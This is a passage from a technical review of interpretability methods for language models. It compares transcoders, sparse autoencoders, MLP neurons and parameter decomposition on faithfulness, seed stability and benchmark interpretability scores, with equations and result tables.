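At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's alignment with the MLP was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also had an alignment of about 0.3, while the other features together had about 0.05. In late layers, keeping the MLP's most active neurons gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's, with the same number of active units.

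The good result for neuron features is partly built into their definition. The MLP's Jacobian, like the transcoder's, is a sum of terms of the form $d\,e^\top$, with one term per neuron. For two such terms,

$$\cos\big(d\,e^\top,\;d'e'^\top\big)=\cos(d,d')\,\cos(e,e'),$$

so a feature that matches a neuron with a similarity above 0.7 on both sides has a contribution with a similarity of at least 0.49 to that neuron's. The result for the other features is more informative. They could have matched the combined effect of many neurons without resembling any one of them, and they mostly did not. An alignment of 0.05 is still far above the 0.0004 or so that unrelated directions would give in 2,560 dimensions, so these features do carry a little information about how the layer responds.

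The Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes in the input. Suppose a layer's output rises in many tiny steps, with a slope that alternates between 0 and 2. A feature with a slope of 1 would follow this output closely, although its derivative would be wrong at every point. Low alignment is therefore evidence that a feature gets the layer's local behaviour wrong, but the feature may still be accurate for larger changes.

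In one case, Shabalin and Piotrowski did test larger changes. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose removal reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder for this layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the output. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched a neuron's output direction reduced accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

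They regard the 24 features as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 did much more damage than removing only the 63 neuron-like ones, which suggests that the 24 affect the answer when the neuron-like ones are missing.

### What remains of the starting weights

If the objective doesn't determine a feature, the feature may depend on its starting weights. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the random starting weights of two TopK transcoders with 262,000 features to the weights after 15,000 training steps. After training, the encoder directions of neuron features were almost orthogonal to their starting directions. Those of the other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, and many were above 0.8. Two unrelated directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

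Shabalin and Piotrowski overstate the result when they describe these features as barely moving. A similarity of 0.48 is an angle of about 61 degrees, so the typical feature changed a lot but kept a clear trace of its random initialization.

Two training runs could learn features that activate on the same text but have different encoder weights, partly because of how training updates the encoder. The gradient for a feature's encoder direction is a weighted sum of the inputs on which the feature is active. Training therefore can't remove any part of the starting direction that is perpendicular to every input, and it only slowly changes parts along which the inputs hardly vary. These parts have little effect on the feature's activations.

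This could make dictionaries look less stable than they are, but it can't explain the whole result. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same thing for a feature, and each also keeps an unrelated starting component with a similarity of 0.48. Their encoder directions then have a similarity of

$$1-0.48^2\approx0.77,$$

which passes the threshold of 0.7. A leftover component can cause a mismatch by itself only if its similarity exceeds about 0.55. For roughly half of the features, then, the two runs must also have learned different encoders or decoders. Comparing the activations of the two transcoders on the same text would show how much of the difference matters.

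In a JumpReLU transcoder with starting weights of the same size, most features that still activated, including those that matched no neuron, had moved far from their starting directions. The features that never activated kept their starting directions. This fits the larger number of shared features in JumpReLU transcoders.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives similar evidence for SAEs. It compares fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with versions that kept the encoder or the decoder at or near random values. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more of the variance in all 30 comparisons. Their individual features were significantly better at detecting concepts in only 21 of the 30, and at changing the model's behaviour in only 20.

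### Starting from the neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski then deliberately changed the starting point. In neuron initialisation, each encoder direction starts as the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with 10% noise added, and every decoder direction starts at zero. The rest of the training is the same.

At a width of 256,000, the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% with the usual random start to 92% with the new one. For decoders, the share rose from 12% to 93%. Training converged to the same loss as with the random start, but faster and with fewer dead features.

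Starting the decoders at zero helps explain why the encoders stay in place. A feature with a zero decoder adds nothing to the output, so its encoder gets no gradient at first. Its decoder moves towards the part of the MLP's output that is still missing when the feature is active. That part includes the output of the neuron whose input direction the encoder copies, so the feature tends to learn that neuron's output direction too. The feature is therefore already useful by the time its encoder starts to move.

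The match is less complete under the stricter definition. In transcoders with $k=32$, nearly all the encoders remained close to a neuron, but 69% of the features did not count as neuron features because their decoder similarity was below 0.6. The table compares this run with the ordinary one and with two methods that force features towards neurons. In one, each feature can be active only when its assigned "parent" neuron is among the most active. The other adds a loss that pulls every feature towards a combination of four neurons. The second column gives the squared error as a share of the output's variance.

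| Training method, $k=32$ | Unexplained variance | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 | 8% |
| Neuron initialisation | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 | 30% |
| Parent neurons | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 | 44% |
| Added neuron loss | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 | 67% |

The first two rows used the same objective and architecture, so the difference between 8% and 30% came from the starting weights alone. The two dictionaries had nearly the same loss. The randomly initialised one had slightly lower unexplained variance (by 0.014), so if these runs are typical, training for reconstruction does not make features more like neurons when few features may be active. The KL divergence was lower with neuron initialisation, but it was highest for the transcoder with the most neuron features, so a loss on the model's output would not consistently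 favour neurons either.

Neuron initialisation should also increase agreement between seeds, since every run starts from directions drawn from the same set of neurons. Agreement produced this way would be weak evidence that the objective determines the features. A shared starting seed can inflate agreement between SAEs for the same reason.

Even when an exact copy of the layer is possible, training does not find every neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated MLP with the same architecture and number of neurons to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, without a sparsity requirement. It left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but reproduced only 72.6% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.7 and 52.2% at 0.9. An MLP with half as many neurons reproduced 28.2% of the originals. The neurons with the strongest average activations were the most likely to reappear. Weak neurons contribute little to the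 error, so training only weakly favors reproducing them exactly. This probably also partly explains why transcoders recovered the known neurons imperfectly in the small model that Korznikov and colleagues built.

### Replacing the transcoder with pruned neurons

If the most reproducible features are copies of neurons, the neurons might serve as the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the $k$ most active neurons of the MLP at each token and used them in place of a transcoder. On Gemma 3 4B, without any correction, the error was larger than the variance of the output. Ameisen and colleagues had already found that neurons did worse than transcoders on reconstruction and predictions.

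They then trained a linear map on the output of the remaining neurons,

$$\hat y = W\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}a_i\,d_i+b=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}a_i\,(W d_i)+b,$$

where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $d_i$ its output direction. The map starts as the identity and learns from both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence of the model's predictions. With this map, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, and the result held across models. The reconstruction error remained much higher. Adding a skip connection and an extra correction for each neuron reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence.

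Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that much of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. This agrees with the earlier analysis of output losses. But the comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because their linear correction was trained on the KL divergence, while most public transcoders were trained on reconstruction alone. In Karvonen's work, a similar linear map alone achieved more than half of the gain from KL fine-tuning an SAE. Giving the transcoders the same linear map and training would show whether the neurons are better.

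The map also makes the replacement less faithful to the neurons than it seems, because each neuron keeps its activations but writes $Wd_i$ instead of $d_i$.

Neurons also did not outperform transcoders on every measure. When circuits had the same number of active units per token, between 10 and 100, the Gemma Scope transcoders left less of the explanation to reconstruction errors than the neurons did, but the TopK transcoders did not.

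### Features that combine several neurons

A feature can describe something real about the layer without matching a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied Gemma 3 4B as it translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted". One of their transcoders had features that responded only to "red". The decoder of one such feature had a similarity of 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, and 0.73 to the output direction of the closest single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such a combination as a unit.

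Features that change between seeds may also reflect a stable structure, such as the shared subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found for SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether transcoders have one, but they suggest that some unstable features may cover a continuous structure slightly differently in each run.

In two public cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to neurons, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is consistent with the shortcuts in the toy model of Lange and colleagues, but a faithful feature that represents computation across several layers would also differ from any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this evidence preliminary.

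Shabalin and Piotrowski say their results are limited to base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants, although one of their case studies used an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Most of the text was English. They compared seeds on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B, with two seeds per setting. Apart from the case studies, their evidence of faithfulness concerns only the Jacobian, so it does not show how the transcoders behave under large interventions.

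No independent group seems to have repeated these tests yet, but related work supports the view that some neurons are useful units. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that are important together on many prompts. A group passed their test if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged.

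One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". Keeping only these six and four neurons that each ranked among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts gave 0.053. But groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. On the other prompts, the computation may be spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

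## Losses that also test the individual features

Reconstruction and output losses depend on the features only through their sum, so different training runs can learn different features. An objective also depends on the individual features if it removes some of them, penalises the links between them, or makes many prediction tasks share them while each task uses only a few. Objectives that remove parts of a network recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but different runs on a small language model still found quite different parts. The many-task approach has a uniqueness theorem, but next-token prediction through a fixed network does not meet its conditions.

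### Removing parts of the weights

Removing an SAE's inactive features tests nothing, because they add nothing to the sum. Every part of a weight matrix, by contrast, acts on every input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore split a network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices,

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

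On an input $x$, part $c$ adds $(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$ to the layer's output. It works like a feature with encoder direction $v_c$ and decoder direction $u_c$, but it has no ReLU to set its activation to zero. There may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

A small trained network predicts the causal importance $g_c(x)$ of each part, a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that we can remove any fraction of the part on this input without changing the network's output, and a value of 1 means that all of it must stay. Each training step multiplies every part by a random factor

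$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c ,$$

with $r_c$ uniform between 0 and 1, and runs the network on the resulting weights. The loss compares the output with the original one, using the KL divergence for language models. It also includes the squared difference between $W$ and the sum of the parts, and a penalty $\sum_c|g_c|^p$ that pushes the importances towards zero.

If training multiplied each part by $g_c$ alone, it would test only one removal per input, that of all the unneeded parts together. The random factors test every combination with some probability, and this can separate two decompositions with the same sum. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input, so that $W$ is the identity matrix, and the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally common. The natural decomposition has two parts, $A$ and $B$, which copy one coordinate each. A lookup decomposition adds a special part for the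 third input,

$$C=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and a part $-C$ to keep the sum equal to $W$. It marks $A$ as needed only on $(1,0)$, $B$ only on $(0,1)$, $C$ only on $(1,1)$, and $-C$ never.

| | Natural | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Parts needed per input | 1.33 | 1 |
| Squared error, all unneeded parts removed | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared error, random removal | 0 | 0.17 |
| Average squared error, most damaging removal | 0 | 1 |

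On $(1,0)$, $C$ and $-C$ cancel only if they are scaled by the same factor, and random factors are almost never equal. No other choice of $A$, $B$ and $C$ avoids this problem. If removing a part doesn't change the output on either $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$, its $v_c$ must be perpendicular to both inputs, so the part does nothing on any input. A ReLU feature can be zero on those two inputs and still be active elsewhere. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is zero on both and 1 on $(1,0)$.

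The test does not help when the data vary too little. In the "animal" and "dog" example, the only inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the identity matrix is also the sum of

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each part of the merged decomposition does nothing on inputs where it isn't needed, so removing it there leaves the output unchanged. This decomposition again needs fewer parts per input than the natural one, so the objective still favours merging the two concepts. Assuming that mechanisms are linear pieces of the weights rules out the lookup decomposition, but only if the inputs vary enough to expose a piece that acts where it shouldn't.

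### Recovery in toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the method on a network that compresses its input features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. Each column of $W$ serves one input feature, so a correct decomposition has one part per column. With 5 features in 2 dimensions and with 40 in 10, the learned parts matched the columns with a mean cosine similarity of 1.000, and their average length was within about 1% of the correct one. They allowed 20 parts for the smaller network, and 15 shrank to almost nothing. An earlier method from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which needs more compute, also found the columns but made them about 10% too short.

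Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix in the middle of the network. A transcoder could split this linear map into ever narrower features as its dictionary grows, but their method found only as many parts as the matrix has dimensions. However, the network needs those parts on almost every input, and any other set of rank-one matrices with the same sum would do equally well, so the objective determines the sum but not how it is divided into parts.

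The correct decomposition was less clear in a network with 50 neurons that approximates 100 functions of the form $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function, and treated the matrix leading out of them as a single block of 50 parts that are always active together. The earlier method had split the second matrix into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure beforehand which split of the second matrix was right, and concluded that it was the single block. Too strong an importance penalty broke the block into roughly one part per function. In versions with more layers, the outcome depended on the random seed.

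Researchers still disagree about whether this kind of network performs computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) and *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reach opposite conclusions, though the second studies a network trained with a different loss. The second paper also works out how its network computes its functions and proposes the network as a test case with a known answer for parameter decomposition, but leaves the tests to future work.

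### Parameter decomposition of a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In addition to random factors, they used gradient ascent to find factors that damage the output as much as possible. In the small example, this gives the natural decomposition the lower total loss over a wider range of penalties. If each needed part adds $\beta$ to the loss, the lookup decomposition has a lower total loss than the natural one when $\beta$ exceeds 0.5 with random removal, but only when $\beta$ exceeds 3 with the most damaging removal.

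They also replaced the small networks that predict importance with one transformer that reads the activations of every layer. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) had argued for using more context. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", a predictor that reads one position at a time must assign the same importance to both occurrences of "bank", although the second probably matters more for predicting "manager".

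The method split the model's 24 non-embedding weight matrices into about 10,000 regularly used parts. The model needed 205 of these per token on average. The original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71. Randomly removing parts raised the loss to 2.84, and keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94.

The decomposition broke down under a longer adversarial search for the most damaging factors. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts are essential to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because an attack can add up tiny interference from many nearly irrelevant parts. They still expect that much higher robustness is achievable, but do not know how much is enough.

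When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of parts available to the parameter decomposition from half to four times the usual amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their features at every size. To check whether the extra features were splits of old ones, they measured the share of units with more than one match in a larger dictionary, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. The share was 57.0% for transcoders and 2.7% for the parameter decomposition. The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because a part with no match in the other decomposition also counts as unsplit, and the comparison between seeds suggests that many parts have no match.

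For that comparison, they trained each method with five seeds, found each unit's most similar unit in another run, and averaged the similarities.

| Method | Training target | Mean similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition, output directions | Model's predictions | 0.48 |
| Parameter decomposition, input directions | Model's predictions | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, whole parts | Model's predictions | 0.28 |
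| Per-layer transcoders | Model's predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Model's predictions | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders | Layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Layer outputs | 0.61 |

Random starting directions gave about 0.13, so the runs share structure. But the decomposition trained with the removal test was at most slightly more reproducible than transcoders trained on the same target, and much less reproducible than transcoders trained on layer outputs. Training transcoders on predictions alone reduced agreement between seeds, as it did for the SAEs of Braun and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists, and suggest there may be a space of equally faithful ones.

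The removal test made the decomposition more robust. Replacing all four MLPs with transcoders trained on the model's predictions raised the cross-entropy loss by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder received the original activations, as in training. The same kind of transcoder raised it by about 3 when each received activations already altered by earlier replacements. The parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both conditions and when it replaced one MLP at a time.

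The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this model as one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models that have public dictionaries. It adds that researchers have not yet checked against a known answer whether parameter decomposition separates a network's actual computations from interference between overlapping directions.

### Penalising links between features

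Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the usual dictionaries of activations but train two of them together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. They want each output feature to depend on only a few input features. Both are TopK SAEs with $k$ active features, and the loss is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| ,$$

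where MSE is the mean squared error and $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. To define it, they decode the input features, run the MLP on the result and encode its output. Unlike Jacobian matching, which compares the derivatives of two functions, this penalty depends on the directions of the individual features. For the active features of an ordinary MLP, the chain rule gives

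$$J=E\,W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma')\,W_{\text{in}}\,D .$$

The rows of $E$ are the encoder directions of the active output features, the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions of the active input features, and $\sigma'$ contains the slope of each neuron's activation function. With 32,000 features on each side, the full matrix has about a billion entries per token, but at most $k^2$ can be nonzero, which is 1,024 for $k=32$. Training the pair of SAEs takes only about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

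How far the penalty determines the features depends on the layer. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input and all features are active. The absolute values of the entries of $J$ sum to 2 when both dictionaries use the same perpendicular axes, and to 2.83 when one dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating both together brings the sum back to 2, so for this linear layer the penalty aligns the dictionaries with each other but doesn't determine which axes they share. Suppose instead that each coordinate has its own neuron and only the first neuron is active. The sum is then 1 if the features follow the neurons and 2 if both dictionaries are rotated by 45 degrees, so the nonlinearity fixes the axes in this case.

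Farnik and colleagues trained such pairs on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in the Jacobian, and for suitable values of $\lambda$ the reconstructions and the model's predictions were only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. Larger values of $\lambda$ mainly damaged the output SAE. The sparsity seems to reflect something the models learned, because the Jacobians were much sparser on trained models than on models with random weights, and the penalty improved sparsity more on trained models.

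To test larger changes, they also subtracted 1 from the input features' activations, which had a median of 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs of input and output features, the derivative predicted almost exactly how much the output feature changed. This supports reading a near-zero derivative as a missing link, at least for changes to one feature at a time.

Their main experiments do not compare the learned features with known mechanisms or between seeds, so they show that sparsely connected dictionaries exist but not that they are unique. The method also assumes that the network's real features have few links. Farnik and colleagues note that sparse computation implies a sparse Jacobian, but not the reverse. The penalty also leaves the "animal" and "dog" ambiguity unresolved. If a layer passes both signals on unchanged, a text about dogs uses two links when the features are separate and only one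 when they are merged.

### Sparse use by many tasks

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove a uniqueness result for representations shared by many tasks. Let $f(x)$ be a vector of true factors, and let task $t$ predict its labels from $W_t f(x)$, where most columns of $W_t$ are zero because the task uses few factors. Suppose the network instead learns $Lf(x)$ for some invertible matrix $L$. The readouts $W_tL^{-1}$ give the same predictions, so accuracy alone does not reveal any mixing of the factors, but these readouts usually have more nonzero columns than $W_t$.

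This can separate "animal" from "dog". Let $a$ and $d$ be the strengths of the two signals. The merged features have activations $a-d$ and $d$. A task that asks whether the text is about an animal needs one separate feature but both merged ones, because $a=(a-d)+d$. A task that asks about dogs needs one feature either way. Across both tasks, the separate features therefore need two links and the merged ones need three. A task about animals other than dogs would favour the merged features, so which features use fewer links depends on which tasks exist.

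The theorem concerns a representation that fits every task as well as possible, with readouts that each use no more coordinates than the true one. Such a representation must equal $f(x)$ up to reordering and rescaling. The factors may be correlated, but the tasks must satisfy strong conditions:

- There are infinitely many of them, and all read the same representation linearly.
- Among the tasks that use a given set of factors, the weights vary in every direction. If every task that used two factors took their sum, one coordinate for the sum would be sparser than the truth.
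- The sets themselves vary. If tasks always used two factors together, mixing those two would leave every readout equally sparse.
- Training must limit each readout to the true number of factors, or at least limit the average.

Lachapelle and colleagues confirmed that a practical version of the method can separate the factors on tasks built from 3D Shapes, a set of images of simple objects. They also cite earlier work showing that language models trained on next-token prediction learn representations that are determined up to an invertible matrix $L$, and sparse readouts could remove this ambiguity.

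We can treat each token of the vocabulary as a task, since its logit is the dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector $w_t$. All tasks then share one representation, as the theorem requires. With an SAE on that activation, feature $i$ has the readout weight $w_t\cdot d_i$, which is zero only if $d_i$ is perpendicular to $w_t$. In 768 dimensions, at most 767 directions of a randomly drawn dictionary can be perpendicular to the same vector. With 46,080 features, every token's readout therefore uses at least 45,313 of them, and the sparsity condition fails. Many of these weights could be small, but any nonzero weight counts in the theorem.

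The tasks also vary too little. The theorem requires readout weights that vary in every direction, which no finite set can do, and a vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens. Finally, the theorem assumes that training has made the readouts sparse, but an end-to-end SAE leaves the network's readouts frozen, and its loss has no term that favours small $w_t\cdot d_i$. Adding a penalty on these weights would bring the objective closer to the theorem's assumptions without satisfying them.

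For an SAE in the middle of the network, every position in a text could serve as a separate task, because the Jacobian of the later layers gives a different linear readout at each position. This would supply far more tasks than the vocabulary does. But the theorem relies on many inputs for each readout, and each position provides only one. The counting argument also applies to these readouts.

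## Effects on interpretability

The losses described so far reward accuracy, sparsity or simple connections, but they don't measure whether a person can understand the features. Researchers test that after training, usually by having a language model explain each feature and checking how well the explanation works. By this measure, end-to-end SAEs with later-layer reconstruction did about as well as local SAEs, and transcoders did better than SAEs. On other benchmarks, training on the model's output helped in some tests and hurt in others. A dictionary can also score well even if its features change from one training run to the next, and the scores don't show what it has left out.

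### Explanations of end-to-end features

Braun and colleagues scored about 200 random features from each SAE on GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each feature from the five texts that activated it most strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on 20 strongly activating texts. The score measures how well the predictions match the true activations.

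The table gives the average score of the SAE trained with later-layer reconstruction minus that of a local SAE, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the end-to-end features were easier to explain.

| Layer | SAEs with similar L0 | SAEs with similar cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
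| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

At a similar L0, there was no clear difference at any layer. At a similar loss increase, the end-to-end features scored higher in layers 2 and 6, and these differences remained significant after correcting for six comparisons.

Sparsity probably explains the gain at layer 6. The end-to-end SAE there had an L0 of 36.8. A local SAE with an L0 of 42.8 matched its score, while one with an L0 of 69.4 scored 0.10 lower. Training on the output therefore seems to help indirectly, by letting the SAE reach the same loss with fewer active features. At layer 10, though, local SAEs with L0s of 74.9 and 162.7 scored about the same, so fewer active features don't always make a dictionary easier to explain.

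Braun and colleagues conclude that end-to-end SAEs gain efficiency without losing interpretability. Their interpretability scores support this for the version also trained to reconstruct later-layer activations, but they report no scores for the plain end-to-end SAE, whose features differed most between seeds.

The test is also lenient, because every text in it activates the feature. Suppose a feature responds to "by" only in phrases like "led by". The explanation "the word 'by'" would predict its activations well on the test texts, although it is wrong about most uses of the word. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the end-to-end SAE's broader features are easier to describe correctly than the local SAE's narrow ones.

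### Benchmarks for KL fine-tuning

Karvonen tested fine-tuned SAEs on SAEBench, a suite of tasks that measure how useful an SAE's features are. Four of its benchmarks matter most here:

- Sparse probing measures how well the activation of a single feature identifies a concept.
- RAVEL measures whether researchers can use the features to change one attribute of something, such as a city's location, while preserving others, such as the language spoken there.
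- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, and measures how far removing the relevant features corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation measures how much a classifier for one concept deteriorates when researchers remove the features for that concept.

Fine-tuning existing SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 15 million tokens had different effects on different types of SAE. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but did worse on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. TopK SAEs showed smaller, less consistent changes, roughly in the opposite direction. They improved on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation but did worse on RAVEL and on a test of removing knowledge from the model.

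Karvonen suggests two reasons for the difference. ReLU SAEs start with larger reconstruction errors, and their L1 penalty makes activations systematically too small, so the KL divergence has more to correct. Both would explain why ReLU SAEs improved more on some benchmarks, but not why they got worse on others.

SAEs trained on the combined loss from start to finish did notably worse than the others on RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, although their cross-entropy scores were similar. They also did worse on feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off on some inputs because a more specific feature also represents the general concept. For example, an "animal" feature might stay off for dogs because the "dog" feature also represents "animal".

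He suspects the cause is correlation between neighbouring tokens in unshuffled text. That can't be the full explanation, because all the SAEs in this comparison, including the one trained only on reconstruction, were trained on the same texts in the same order. Correlated tokens may do more harm with an output loss, but he did not test this for end-to-end training.

Karvonen also suggests that the benchmarks may be at fault. They give higher scores to neatly separated concepts, but the network's own representations may be more entangled, so an end-to-end SAE could be more faithful to the network and still score lower. Comparing dictionaries on a network with known features would help decide between this explanation and the simpler one, that the features are worse.

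Fine-tuning may be useful in practice for circuit analysis, where researchers trace how features lead to a prediction. The part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct becomes an error term, which is often among the largest contributors and has no interpretation. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders makes the problem worse, and according to Karvonen, these replacement models match the original's output only about half the time. He expects a lower KL divergence to help, but did not run circuit-level tests.

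### Transcoders and SAEs

The blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues, which slightly favoured transcoders, covered only 50 features of each kind. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared many more, using three automated scores. For each score, a language model is given a written explanation of a feature. In detection, it decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some words highlighted and decides whether those words activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation at each token. They used 500 features per dictionary for detection and fuzzing, and 50 for simulation, which needs more computation.

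At the same reconstruction loss, transcoders and skip transcoders generally had higher interpretability scores (the average of detection and fuzzing) than SAEs with the same number of features. Their scores also varied less from feature to feature. In every model tested, skip transcoders scored higher than SAEs and raised the cross-entropy loss less. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites the same results and notes that ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs, a problem the skip connection fixes.

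These scores measure the interpretability of the features but not of the skip connection. If the skip connection's dense matrix computes part of the layer's output, the average feature can become easier to explain while a larger share of the computation goes unexplained. The result shows that skip transcoders have more interpretable features, but not how much of the layer's output those features account for.

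### Transcoders and neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the MLP's own neurons, again counting each neuron as two units. In their sort evaluation, a language model sees ten texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then decides which of the two units a new text activates. The task is harder if a unit responds to several unrelated things. They ran 500 trials for each setting.

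Neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as the features of a public transcoder when the texts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations. A neuron's weaker activations seem to fall into several distinct groups of contexts, each coherent on its own.

Transcoder features that copy a neuron are active less often than the neuron, so they leave out many of the weaker activations that make neurons hard to interpret. This may explain part of the transcoder's advantage. Setting a separate, higher activation threshold for each neuron would show how much of the advantage remains.

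Neurons did better than transcoder features on sparse probing. The test covered 113 classification tasks and nine model-transcoder pairs. It measured AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When classifiers used a single unit, the average AUC ranged from 0.837 to 0.883 for neurons and from 0.785 to 0.849 for transcoder features. Neurons still did better in every pair when classifiers could use more units.

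Transcoders did much better at recognising specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", and for each one looked for the unit in the first six layers that best detected it. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the phrase.

| Model | Units | Share of phrases found in the top text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2 transcoder | 75.6% |
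| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka TopK transcoder | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Neurons | 20.1% |

The last row shows a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token. Its neurons found nearly as many phrases as the better Qwen transcoder, which suggests that some of the benefit of transcoders comes from having more units.

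The two Qwen transcoders had similar AUCs, but one found eight times as many phrases as the other. A feature can therefore separate the examples in a probing test without representing the concept. On Gemma 3 4B, classifiers using eight neurons reached an AUC above 0.98 in each of the six layers, even though none of the best single neurons had the phrase in its top text.

Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents the concepts that only transcoders separate. They compared seeds only at layer 22, far from the early layers where they searched for phrases, so it is unclear whether a second transcoder would learn the same phrase features. They also used no systematic human ratings.

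### Information that the outputs barely use

A score for the features in a dictionary doesn't measure what the dictionary leaves out. An output loss removes whatever the predictions depend on least, which helps in explaining predictions but is a drawback for some audits. An auditor may want to know whether a model's activations contain a user's likely age, or signs that a text is like a test, even if this information hardly affects the model's answers on ordinary text.

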